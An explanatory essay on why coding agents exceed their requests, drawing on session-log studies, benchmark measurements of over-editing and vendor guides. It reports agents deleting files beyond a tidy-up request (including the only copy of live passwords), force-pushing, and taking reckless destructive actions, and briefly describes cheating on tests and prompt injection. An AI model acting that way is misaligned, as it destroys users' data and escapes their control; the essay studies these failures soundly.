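# Why coding agents do more than they were asked

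## How a coding agent works and what counts as exceeding the task

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading a software project's files, editing the code and running commands until it ends the loop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The user types a request in ordinary English, often only a sentence or two, and the agent makes the requested change, often along with others. A developer who asked for one bug fix may also get new safety checks, a rewrite of a neighboring function, documentation and tests. Occasionally the agent also deletes a file or changes a setting that the request didn't mention.

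Scope expansion is any work an agent does beyond the requested scope, which is the set of changes and actions that the user stated or reasonably implied. The term applies whether or not the user is glad to have the extra work.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act on a computer. Developers call this software the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that gives the model its tools and manages its input. A tool is an operation that the model can request by name, such as opening a file, replacing a line or running a command. The harness also holds standing instructions, which accompany every request, and permission rules, which determine what the agent may do without asking the user.

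In its documentation for developers, Anthropic breaks the loop into five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with the standing instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with text, with requests to use tools, or with both.
3. The harness carries out those operations and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The model reads the longer conversation and replies again. This can go on for dozens of rounds.
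5. When a reply contains no tool request, the loop ends and the user receives that reply as the final message.

Anthropic's worked example starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and checks whether the result is correct. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It opens two files, edits one, reruns the tests, which now pass, and writes a one-line report to the user.

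OpenAI's Codex follows the same cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that the main output is often the code the agent writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) defines the full set of these changes, the patch, as the difference between the project's files at the start and end of the run. The patch therefore includes anything the agent added and did not remove, but not scratch files it created and then deleted. It also excludes effects outside the project, such as a change to a live database.

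The basic loop does not compare the patch with the request. A harness can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but the model normally ends the run. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops work on everyday requests when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Similarly, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the model generates the signal that ends its turn.

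Anthropic advises users to give the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite, because otherwise the only signal to stop is that the work looks done. A failing test shows that work remains, but an ordinary test suite will pass a patch with many unrequested changes as long as they break nothing. Some checks even lead the agent to do more unnecessary work. Anthropic warns that a second model told to find gaps in a patch will usually report some, even when the work is sound, and that an agent that tries to fix them all will over-engineer the code.

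### Two stages of training

The model's habits in the loop come from two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and code, so it absorbs programmers' conventions along with programming languages. In post-training, it then learns to carry out requests.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two common methods of post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the outputs instead, for instance by running tests on the model's code. The score is the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

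The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained a coding model. Cursor started with an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. It then trained the model on coding tasks in the same harness that customers use. The model made several attempts at each task, and training adjusted it according to how good each attempt was. Cursor rewarded correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, with further rewards for coding style and communication.

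### One bug report, followed through a run

Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer complains, and the shop's developer types, "We still charge shipping on orders of exactly 50 euros. Please fix."

The agent searches the project for the word "shipping" and opens the file it finds. The file contains a function (a named block of code that does one job) that calculates the shipping fee. One line waives the fee when the order total is greater than 50, but it should do so when the total is greater than *or equal to* 50. The agent corrects the comparison by adding one character and runs the existing tests, which pass. The agent could stop here, because this is the minimal fix, the smallest change that makes the code do what the developer asked.

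The agent continues, adding input checks to the function so that a negative or non-numeric total produces an error. It adds an option that lets other parts of the program set a threshold other than 50. It rewrites the neighboring sales tax function, which does similar arithmetic in a clumsier style, to match. Then it writes five tests: one each for orders of 49.99, 50 and 50.01 euros, one for a negative total and one for the new option. The patch is now about ninety lines long, although the bug needed only a one-line correction. All the tests pass, and in its closing message the agent reports that it fixed the bug and made the shipping code more robust.

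Real runs can look much like this. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a short function with a similar boundary error. Changing one line makes all five of the task's tests pass. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and special handling for missing values. Its version also passed all five tests.

### Three kinds of scope expansion

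The input checks, the new option and the rewritten tax function are over-editing because they change more existing code than the fix needs. The option is a borderline case, since a user would call it a feature, but it alters a function that already existed. Over-editing gives the developer more changed lines to review. It can also change how the program behaves. If the shop records refunds as orders with a negative total, the agent's new check will make every refund fail. None of the five new tests will reveal this problem, and one of them will pass because it expects negative totals to produce an error.

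Tests and documentation are added deliverables that leave the existing code unchanged. Goel and colleagues measure test edits separately from code edits and observe that a reviewer may welcome many of the tests. In the shop's case, most developers would want the test for an order of exactly 50 euros, since it would catch the bug they reported if it came back. The tests for negative totals and for the new option are harder to defend because they only cover code that itself went beyond the task.

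Out-of-scope actions are acts outside the requested scope that change files, settings or outside systems, or that read sensitive data. The shop run described so far has no clear case, but there would be one if the agent had deleted an old file of payment passwords as clutter, or put the new version of the shop live without telling anyone. Read literally, the definition also covers the rewritten tax function, since that edit changes a file. The practical difference is that a developer can review and discard a patch before it affects any customer, whereas the password file would already be gone by the time of the review.

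Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built test scenarios around actions of this kind. In one, a user asked for a casual tidy-up of a folder with five files, two of them trash. Claude Code deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A test that checked only whether the trash was gone would have recorded a success.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

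It is hard to judge what is "reasonably implied" because real requests are short. Cursor compared public benchmarks with an internal one built from its engineers' actual sessions. The median task description was 390 characters in the internal benchmark, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public ones, but the median change was larger, at 181 lines against 7 to 10. Model makers intend the agent to fill in what the request leaves out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents filling in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

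A purely literal agent would be close to useless. The shop's developer never asked the agent to search the project or run the tests, but would be annoyed if it had done neither. Suppose the checkout page says "Free shipping on orders over 50 euros", which is slightly wrong after the fix. The developer didn't ask the agent to correct that sentence, and no test will fail if it stays. Many developers would still consider the correction part of the same bug, while others would want the agent to mention the sentence and leave it alone, and the request doesn't specify which to do.

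Tang and colleagues met the same difficulty when they sorted episodes from real session logs in which developers pushed back against an agent. In 44% of the episodes they classed as misread intent, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. For example, a developer asks for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent builds a page that scrolls forever. Of the episodes they classed as overreach, in which the agent goes beyond what the developer asked for, 39% also involved misread intent. This overlap is consistent with many agents exceeding the task because they misunderstand it, although the labels cannot establish causation.

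A project's rules can also change what counts as part of the task. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for agents, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format. The sample file on the format's website includes the line "Add or update tests for the code you change, even if nobody asked." If the shop's project had that line, at least some of the five tests would count as part of the task. An explicit instruction from the user would still override it.

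Rules can also narrow the scope. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, published a small trial in which one instruction to keep changes scoped made patches 26% smaller on an ambiguous task, because the agent left out defensive code that nobody had asked for. The exact percentage deserves little weight, since it is a median of five runs per condition and an earlier attempt with one run per condition gave a misleading answer about speed and cost. Written limits are also less reliable in long sessions. When a conversation outgrows what the model can read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that early instructions may get lost, which could include a limit such as "touch nothing else."

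The same patch can therefore be excessive in one project and expected in the next, so the patch alone is weak evidence of excess. Goel and colleagues treat their count of unneeded edits as an upper bound, since code that no test requires may still serve what the developer wanted. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by planting small bugs in working programs, so that they know the minimal fix in advance. This narrows their study, which leaves out feature requests and deliberate restructuring, where a user may want broad changes.

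### Neighboring problems

Several other kinds of agent misbehavior can look like scope expansion in a news story or a bug tracker. One is cheating on tests, a form of reward hacking. An agent that deletes a failing test, or writes code that returns the right answer only for the test's own inputs, has avoided the work it was asked to do. An agent that expands the scope does that work and then makes changes nobody requested.

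In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or a file, and the agent obeys them when it reads the text. The unwanted action then comes from an outsider's instructions. Qu and colleagues rule this out by using only harmless requests that the agent could complete without overstepping. Failing at a task is also different from exceeding it. If the agent had reversed the comparison, so that only orders *under* 50 euros shipped free, it would have made a mistake within its task.

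Sources draw the lines between these categories differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates errors of execution from the pursuit of a wrong objective, and groups misunderstandings with malicious instructions under the second. Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it, which Qu and colleagues would probably class as an out-of-scope action. Tang and colleagues have a separate category for agents that break an explicit rule, which includes cases where a developer demanded minimal code and the agent over-engineered it. Those cases are also scope expansion, so the overreach category alone undercounts scope expansion.

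### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for why an agent with a working one-character fix would write another ninety lines, and more than one can be true.

- **Inferred wishes.** The agent has a helpfulness prior, a learned expectation that people who ask for a change also want related improvements, and it acts on that expectation.
- **Unpunished excess.** Post-training relied on a pass-only reward, which depends on whether the tests pass and ignores the size and content of the patch, so the model never learned to leave the extras out.
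- **Maximizing.** The agent pushes some objective as high as it can instead of stopping at a level that is good enough, and so it keeps adding to the patch for as long as an addition promises any gain.

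## What developers and model makers report

Evidence about scope expansion in everyday use comes from developers and the companies that make the models. Some developers publish logs in which they complain to their agents. The companies describe their models' habits in customer guides and in system cards, the long safety documents that accompany new models. Neither group set out to count unrequested work, so their reports require caution as evidence of how often it happens.

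### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

The largest study of such logs, by Tang and colleagues, combined two public collections. One holds 14,789 sessions that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory and placed in public repositories (a repository contains a project's files and their history). The other holds 5,785 sessions from an early release of a dataset called SWE-chat. Together they cover 1,639 repositories and run from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest in a terminal, where developers type commands to use agents such as Claude Code.

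GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, with supporting quotations. This produced 29,896 records, many of them unsound. In some, GPT-5.4 had criticized the agent for something the developer never objected to. In others, it had blamed the agent for a failure that could not be confirmed from the log. The researchers had GPT-5.4 check every record against its own quotations, which left 16,118. The model then labeled each remaining episode by its form, cause, damage and resolution. An episode could have more than one form.

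Two experts read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% genuine. Annotators rated 30 sessions for missed episodes, on a scale where 2 means that none were missed, and the average was 1.77. To test the labels, two researchers coded 100 records, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answer on the form of the problem 84% of the time. A sample of 100 would contain only about ten cases of overreach, so this is a weak test of how well the model identifies overreach. The overall mix of forms looks more reliable, since Claude Opus 4.8 produced a similar mix when the researchers reran the whole procedure with it on 500 sessions.

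About 1,640 of the 16,118 episodes (10.20%) were self-initiated overreach, meaning the agent acted on something the developer had not requested and the developer objected. Overreach ranked sixth among seven forms, far behind violations of an explicit constraint (38.33%) and misread intent (26.95%). It made up a larger share of the complaints in code editors (11.50%) than in terminals (7.80%).

### From complaints to sessions

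The 10.20% is a share of visible complaints, not of sessions. There were 1,640 episodes of overreach in 20,574 sessions, or about eight per hundred. Some sessions contain several episodes, so at most 8% of sessions have a recorded complaint about overreach.

The share of sessions in which an agent did unrequested work could be much higher than these figures show, because an episode counted only if the developer noticed the extra work, minded it and said so in the chat. In the shipping example, the episode would not count if the developer deleted the new threshold option without comment or never noticed it.

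In about 2,060 of the 13,778 rejected records (14.97%), GPT-5.4 had criticized an unrequested action but the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. That is more than the total number of overreach episodes counted. Some of those developers were probably glad of the extra work, and some of the actions may have been a reasonable part of the task. The 2,060 records also don't include every silent case, because the researchers had told GPT-5.4 to record only episodes with visible pushback.

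Tang and colleagues also told the model not to record failures in work that the agent had decided to do on its own, such as "self-initiated refactoring" (restructuring code without changing what it does). The model still recorded about 1,640 overreach episodes, presumably because the developer's complaint revealed an intention to compare the work against. A strict reading of the instruction would still have excluded some episodes that the overreach label was meant to catch, which would make 10.20% too low even as a share of complaints. However, Tang and colleagues expect developers to fix small coding errors silently more often than they let overreach pass without comment, so overreach is probably overrepresented relative to ordinary bugs, which pushes the figure up.

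### What the overreach looked like

Two patterns recur in these episodes. In one, the agent treats a question as permission to change something. For example, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape format. The agent assumed landscape was a mistake and changed the document's proportions to 4:3. The developer explained that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape, so the edit had to be undone.

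In the other pattern, an agent given a narrow task also adds infrastructure or changes the architecture. Tang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. They classed this as a constraint violation because the developer had set a limit.

The slide episode is labeled both overreach and misread intent, as are 39% of the overreach episodes. The two forms also appeared in the same session 1.39 times as often as chance would predict, the strongest link between any two forms in the study. Some developers may write vaguer requests than others, which would produce both problems.

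GPT-5.4 attributed 66.99% of the overreach episodes to a cause that the researchers define as knowing what was requested and choosing to do more. This is weak evidence that most agents overstep knowingly, because a chat log doesn't reliably show what an agent knew, and the two human coders agreed on causes only 65% of the time. The label also nearly restates the problem as its cause, and it gives little help in choosing among the three explanations.

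Developers were more likely to take over the work themselves after overreach than after any other kind of problem. They did so in 13.33% of the overreach episodes with a visible resolution, compared with 5.52% for all kinds of problem together. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing in a prompt exactly what the agent should roll back. Only 9.33% of all episodes had a visible resolution. If the rate was similar for overreach, the 13.33% represents only around 20 takeovers in about 150 episodes. The true number of takeovers is surely larger, since the researchers could count only those that developers mentioned in the chat.

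Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints about overreach fell as a share of all complaints, and the total number of complaints per user message also fell. The fall in share is clear in code editors, but in terminal sessions it is too small to distinguish from chance. Better models are a plausible reason, though the mix of agents and users also changed over this period.

Part of the fall in overreach may also be due to how complaints were classified. Constraint violations grew as a share of complaints while overreach shrank. If developers responded to early overreach by adding limits such as "minimal changes only" to their prompts, the same extra work would now count as a constraint violation. The study did not test this.

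### Pushback and discarded code in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who install Entire.io, a tool that logs an agent's work and links it to commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The dataset has grown since Tang and colleagues used it, and by September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, more than three times as many sessions as in April. Because the two studies share some data, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples.

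In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of prompts. The researchers did not sort these cases by whether the agent had done more than it was asked. Their categories are corrections, rejections and reports that something does not work, so a complaint about an unwanted feature and a complaint about a wrong color can receive the same label. The labeling instructions also count a change of mind as a correction, with the example "on second thought, skip the tests". The labels are also rough. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned them, and on a test set of 100 prompts it agreed with the human coders 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback.

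Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Real requests are short, so the agent must usually have settled any open question about scope without asking the user.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code was kept. They replayed each agent's edits in order, marked every line the agent had written, and compared the result with what the developer committed. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. Developers deleted another 29.8%, which accounted for most of the loss. The researchers examined 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

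Developers delete code for many reasons, such as when it doesn't work, the plan changes, or the agent was only trying something out, so that 29.8% is not a reliable measure of the excess. Surviving code can also include plenty that nobody requested. If the shop's developer had accepted all ninety lines of the shipping patch, its survival rate would have been 100%. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, but Baumann and colleagues caution that this higher rate may only mean that those users checked less.

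Survival appears to have risen by 15 percentage points in five months, from 44.3% in the April release, but this change is just as hard to interpret. Over the same period, Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8% and the number of repositories more than tripled, so the rise could reflect different users and tools as much as code closer to what developers wanted. Sessions in which the developer abandoned all the output are often missing from both releases because their logs are never committed.

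### What Anthropic has told its customers

Anthropic's statements cover an earlier period than the SWE-chat data and describe the form of the extra work in more detail. In early 2025, developers complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, did far more than they asked. Anthropic released its next generation, Claude 4, in May. In its prompting guide for those models, Anthropic explained that it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who wanted the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models might now have to ask for it. In the guide's example for customers moving from Sonnet 3.7, a request for "an analytics dashboard" is followed by a sentence asking for as many relevant features and interactions as possible.

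Anthropic treated the extras as something some customers would miss. A company that hears both complaints and praise about a habit has no simple reason to train it away entirely. A model that learned from both groups of customers could plausibly come to act as if people want more than they ask for.

Anthropic's updated guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept this advice and had no section on over-engineering. In November 2025, the guidance for Claude Opus 4.5 added one, under the heading "Overeagerness and file creation." Anthropic warned that the new model tended to over-engineer by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody had requested. It offered customers text to add to their prompts, which included the sentence "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up" and ruled out error handling for situations that cannot occur. Together these instructions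 cover most of what the agent added to the shipping patch.

The same edition of the guide still told customers that newer models might need an explicit request before they did more than the task required. Both pieces of advice can hold, because a model can build a plainer dashboard than its predecessor and still wrap a one-line fix in a new helper function. But together they make it hard to describe the period since Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a steady trend toward either more or less unrequested work.

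Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, extends the over-engineering warning to Claude Opus 4.6. The suggested text now also includes a line against adding comments or type annotations to code that the model did not otherwise change. A separate warning says that without guidance, Opus 4.6 might act out of scope by deleting files, posting to external services or "force-pushing" (overwriting a project's shared history).

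Anthropic's guides to its mid-2026 models describe milder forms of the same habits. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* lists staying in scope among the model's strengths in office work such as financial analysis, but notes that the model can occasionally draft an email nobody asked for or make defensive backup copies of a project's code. It also offers an instruction against unrequested tidying and refactoring at higher "effort," a setting that controls how much the model deliberates and explores. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add unrequested steps or apply its own judgment about what the task should be.

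Anthropic still addresses the subject for some newer models. Its table of what distinguishes each model lists "initiative and scope" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and "approvals" and "code ownership" for Claude Fable 5.2. The entry for Claude Opus 5.5 has no such item, but the table covers only differences from earlier models, so Opus 5.5 may behave much like Opus 5 in this respect.

Adding an instruction does not always solve the problem. In *Agent behavior*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user described a form field that kept showing an old value after the page loaded. The right fix was to correct one faulty check, which would have taken two or three lines, but the agent wrote a new helper function of more than 15 lines. The project's rules already required minimal changes. When the user complained, the agent agreed that it had been wrong, then did the same thing on the next task. One user's report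 does not show how common this is.

### System cards

Customer guides are meant to help people get good results, so they concentrate on habits that a prompt can change. System cards cover behavior that might make a model unsafe to release, but over-engineering can also matter there as a limit on what a model can do. According to *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review of that model's July 2026 system card, Anthropic said Opus 5 was weaker than Fable 5 in biology because it checked its own work unproductively and over-engineered because it misjudged the scope of tasks.

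Mowshowitz accepts that these faults made the model fail some experiments, but doubts that they are much evidence of what it could do with a skilled user, who would notice the wasted effort and give better instructions. His objection concerns the model's potential for harm. The failed experiments are still some of the better evidence from a maker of how Opus 5 behaves when nobody corrects it, since they show scope expansion making the model fail at its task, not just wasting a reviewer's time. Anthropic nevertheless reports no new concerning alignment properties in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, so it evidently does not regard over-engineering as a new safety problem.

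In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its researchers concluded from analyses of the model's internal activity that the model is aware that such actions are transgressive while it takes them. If they are right, misunderstanding the request cannot fully explain those cases. However, the finding concerns severe actions and does not show that a model is aware of overstepping when it writes an unnecessary helper function.

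Anthropic's statements about its own models are good evidence that scope expansion happens, since a company gains little by inventing faults in its own product. But they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because the guides use words such as "tendency," "can" and "occasionally" without giving the number of tasks or the share that went wrong. Counting warnings is also an unfair way to compare companies, because one that tests for over-engineering and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Measuring frequency requires someone to examine every patch from a set of tasks, including those that drew no complaint.

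## Whole-repository patches: what is extra, and when it is written

Researchers who examine every patch from a set of real bug reports and feature requests need a way to tell which parts are extra, because such tasks have no known minimal fix. The original developer's patch can't serve as one, because other patches would also have worked and the developer's may contain extras of its own. Goel and colleagues therefore remove each part of an agent's patch in turn and check whether the tests still pass. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, also finds the step of the run in which the agent wrote each part. The timing affects the choice of remedy, because a cleanup tool could remove leftovers from debugging, but extras written along with the fix would probably require a change in the model.

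### Removing a patch block by block

The method has four stages:

1. **Replay the run.** An agent's log records each editing command but not the state of the files in between. The researchers repeat the edits in order on the original files and note which step last changed each line. They discard a run if the replay does not end in exactly the patch that the agent submitted, which happened in about 3% of the SWE-bench Verified runs described below.
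2. **Split the patch into blocks.** A block is a continuous stretch of changed lines in one file. Changes separated by a single untouched line form one block, and so does a whole new file. Each block counts as code, tests, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting.
3. **Trace each block to a step.** A block belongs to the latest step that changed any of its lines. Two simple rules and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, then label the purpose of that step, such as exploring the code, trying out an idea, applying the fix or refining it.
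4. **Remove the block and rerun the task's tests.** If a test fails, the patch needed the block. If they all pass, the block counts as unneeded. The researchers then restore it and remove the next one.

Necessity precision is the share of blocks that the patch needed. For a patch with k blocks,

NP = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k,

where nᵢ is 1 if removing block i makes a test fail and 0 if it does not. A score of 1 means that no single block can go.

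Goel and colleagues illustrate this with an invented function, parse_date(), which turns text into a date. It crashes on empty text when it should return an empty result. The developer's fix adds two lines. The agent explores the code, reproduces the crash with a small script and then makes four changes:

| Step | Change | Purpose | Tests after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Checks the type of the input | Trying out an idea | Pass |
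| 4 | Logs debugging information | Trying out an idea | Pass |
| 5 | Handles empty text | Fix | Fail |
| 6 | Renames a variable | Refinement | Pass |

In step 7 the agent deletes its script, so the finished patch has four blocks. Only one of them is necessary, so the patch's necessity precision is 1/4.

The score can be too high. In the shipping example, if the agent had put its new input checks directly above the comparison it corrected, the checks and the correction would have formed one block. The tests would fail without that block, so the patch would score a perfect 1. Any patch with a single code block gets that score, and half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's have only one. The score can also be too low. If two blocks do the same necessary job, the tests still pass when only one is removed, so both look unneeded although one has to stay.

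### Larger patches, mostly because of tests

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks, mostly requests for new features, in five programming languages. Every patch passed its task's tests, so the study does not cover over-editing in failed runs.

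On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. This ratio is inflated because it compares the agents' code, tests and documentation with developer patches that exclude tests, which the benchmark keeps in a separate file for grading. Without the agents' test files, the ratio falls to 1.09. For code alone, it is 0.86, so the median model changed less code than the developers did.

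Goel and colleagues count all unneeded blocks and all test edits as extra. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting. The 61% doesn't measure whether the tests were useful, because grading overwrites the agent's test files and removing one usually cannot change the result. On DeepSWE, 58% of the extra edits were code, 26% tests, and 12% documentation. A DeepSWE patch has about six times as many blocks, and a feature request leaves an agent many more decisions about what to build than a bug report does.

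An earlier generation of agents also produced patches more than twice the size of developers', but for a different reason. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared patches from 28 systems on the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches. All 28 systems changed more lines, and the median system changed 122% more. Tests explain little of this, because in the median system only seven of the solved tasks included edits to tests or leftover scripts for reproducing the bug. One system, Trae, had none and still changed 98% more lines than the developers. The median patch also added 44% more branching, meaning separate paths through the code.

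Agents may have learned to write tighter code between 2025 and 2026, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they calculate size differently. Luo and colleagues average the ratios for each task, so a ten-line patch where the developer changed two lines counts as 400% more and raises the average considerably. Goel and colleagues divide the total lines of code agents changed by the total for developers, which gives small fixes little weight.

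Luo and colleagues also examined which system features were associated with large patches. Systems that revise their patch repeatedly changed 406% more lines than developers, compared with 96% more for those that do not. The twelve most successful systems also wrote larger patches than the twelve least successful (223% against 118%). An explicit instruction to keep changes minimal seemed to make no difference. Systems with one changed 209% more lines than developers, compared with 191% more for systems without one. However, these comparisons are between different products, and a team may have added the instruction because its system wrote too much.

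### Whether the code was needed

The size of a patch does not show whether all its code was needed. Goel and colleagues also report necessity precision for code blocks alone, or code necessity for short. On SWE-bench Verified, agents averaged 0.887 and developers 0.864 on the same tasks. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were nearly equal, with agents at 0.797 and developers at 0.785.

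On average, then, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. Many patches have only one block and score 1 whatever it contains, which lowers this figure. Among patches with at least two blocks, agents averaged about 0.75 and developers 0.729, so roughly a quarter of the blocks in a typical larger patch could be removed without a test failing.

The task tests are a rough standard, though, because they don't cover everything a good fix does. By these tests, a third of the developers' own code blocks are unneeded. As a further check, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code with various inputs. They ran the scripts on three versions of the program: one with the agent's full patch, one with that patch minus the block being checked, and one with the developer's patch instead. Under this stricter check, a block also counts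 as needed if removing it takes away behavior that the developer's patch also produces.

Under the stricter check, the agents' average rises to 0.925 and the developers' to 0.970, so the agents go from leading by 2.3 percentage points to trailing by 4.5. Twelve models now score significantly below the developers, and none scores significantly above them.

This reversal is partly a result of the check itself, which uses the developer's patch as the model answer. A developer's block passes if removing it changes the program's behavior in any way the scripts detect, but an agent's block has to change the behavior in the same way as the developer's patch. When the researchers counted any change in behavior as proof that a block was needed, for both agents and developers, the agents were slightly ahead again, at 0.978 against 0.970.

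The stricter check is still more useful for judging scope, because the behavior of the developer's version is a reasonable stand-in for what the issue called for. It also shows that the agents' unneeded code usually affects what the program does. The researchers could run the scripts on 3,559 of the agents' blocks that the task tests didn't need. Removing the block changed the program's behavior in 89% of cases, for example by raising or suppressing an error on unusual inputs. In 45%, the developer's version behaved like the agent's version with the block removed, so the agent had changed something that the developer had left alone.

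The location of the flagged code supports the same conclusion. About 43% of the flagged blocks are outside every function the developer changed, compared with 18% of all the agents' code blocks. No human reviewer has yet judged whether the flagged blocks should be removed, so maintainers might welcome some of them.

### What the added tests are worth

Tests are the largest part of the excess on SWE-bench Verified, and 81.5% of the agents' patches there edit a test file. To measure the value of these tests, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' code across 271 tasks and counted how many each set of tests caught. The agents' added tests caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the tests that already existed in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's grading tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the grading tests missed, about 5% of the total.

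A maintainer would have good reason to keep many of these tests, whether or not the issue asked for them. But the tests are less useful for unneeded code, where they caught only 31.2% of the bugs, compared with 73.2% in code the patch needed. Agents therefore often add unrequested behavior without testing it well.

Models differ greatly in how often they add tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited tests in all 400 of its analyzed patches, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. Both models used the same harness and benchmark, so the difference seems to come mainly from the models.

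### When agents write the extras

Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified in steps that applied the fix, and 11% in steps that refined an existing fix. On DeepSWE the shares were 72% and 22%. Only 154 of the SWE-bench Verified blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or trying out an idea. This contradicted the prediction the team had registered before the main experiments, that much of the unneeded code would be debugging residue, such as print statements and abandoned experiments.

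Fix steps produced 83% of the unneeded code but also about 87% of the needed code, so the 83% doesn't show that they are especially wasteful. About 25% of the code blocks from fix steps were unneeded, compared with 29% from refinement steps, so the rate was only slightly higher on a second pass over the code. Refinements made up only about a tenth of all code blocks.

These labels have some weaknesses. A second language model, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the assigned purpose for 84% of 10,000 sampled steps, and no human checked them. A block that the agent drafted while debugging and revised during the fix also counts as part of the fix. Most importantly, a run can have many fix steps, so if an agent corrected the bug in one and added an unrequested option in the next, the method would assign both to the fix.

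A separate experiment on early stopping addresses that last problem. In 4,860 of the 6,728 SWE-bench Verified runs, there was a point after the agent began editing the program when all the tests it ran had passed. In 3,035 of those runs (62%), the agent kept editing after the first such point. The researchers cut off 3,031 of these runs there and graded the unfinished patches.

Stopping early removed almost no code. The number of code blocks fell from 7,419 to 7,269, and code necessity rose only from 0.700 to 0.710. Most of the unneeded code was already in the patch when the agent's tests first passed. The shipping run is therefore unusual in that the agent added the extra code after a passing test run.

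The result covers only code, not tests, so it is easy to overstate. In 2,939 of the runs, the unfinished patch already solved the task but differed from the final one. The agent's later edits changed code in just 208 of these runs. In 1,472, or half, they changed only tests, documentation or configuration. In the other 1,259, the edits cancelled out, as when an agent makes a change and then undoes it.

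The experiment also covers only runs in which the agent kept editing after the first passing run. It leaves out 1,825 runs in which editing ended at that point and 1,868 that had no passing run. The starting value of 0.700 is well below the average for all patches, so the runs in the experiment may not be typical.

The code may also have worked before the first passing run. An agent may write the correct line, add three extra checks and only then run a test, so cutting the run off at that test would keep all three checks. The experiment shows that the agent adds little code after seeing its tests pass, but not that it adds little after solving the problem.

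The appendices give the timing of the added tests for 5,439 patches. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote all the tests that remained in the final patch after the last code edit that the patch needed. In 31.3% it wrote them in the same step as that edit, with none earlier, and in 16.7% it wrote at least one before that edit. Only 8.7% of the runs show a test failing before the fix and passing afterward, the standard way to show that a test detects the bug. GPT-6 Astra wrote at least one test before the fix in 62.6% of its patches with test edits, compared with 6.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agents thus often write code and tests at different times, which is relevant to whether they are maximizing something.

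Other studies find that agents take many more steps after solving the task, though most of these don't change the patch. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when five models first had a correct patch on three benchmarks. In its main settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a successful run came after that point. The agents were mostly checking and exploring, but later edits occasionally broke the fix.

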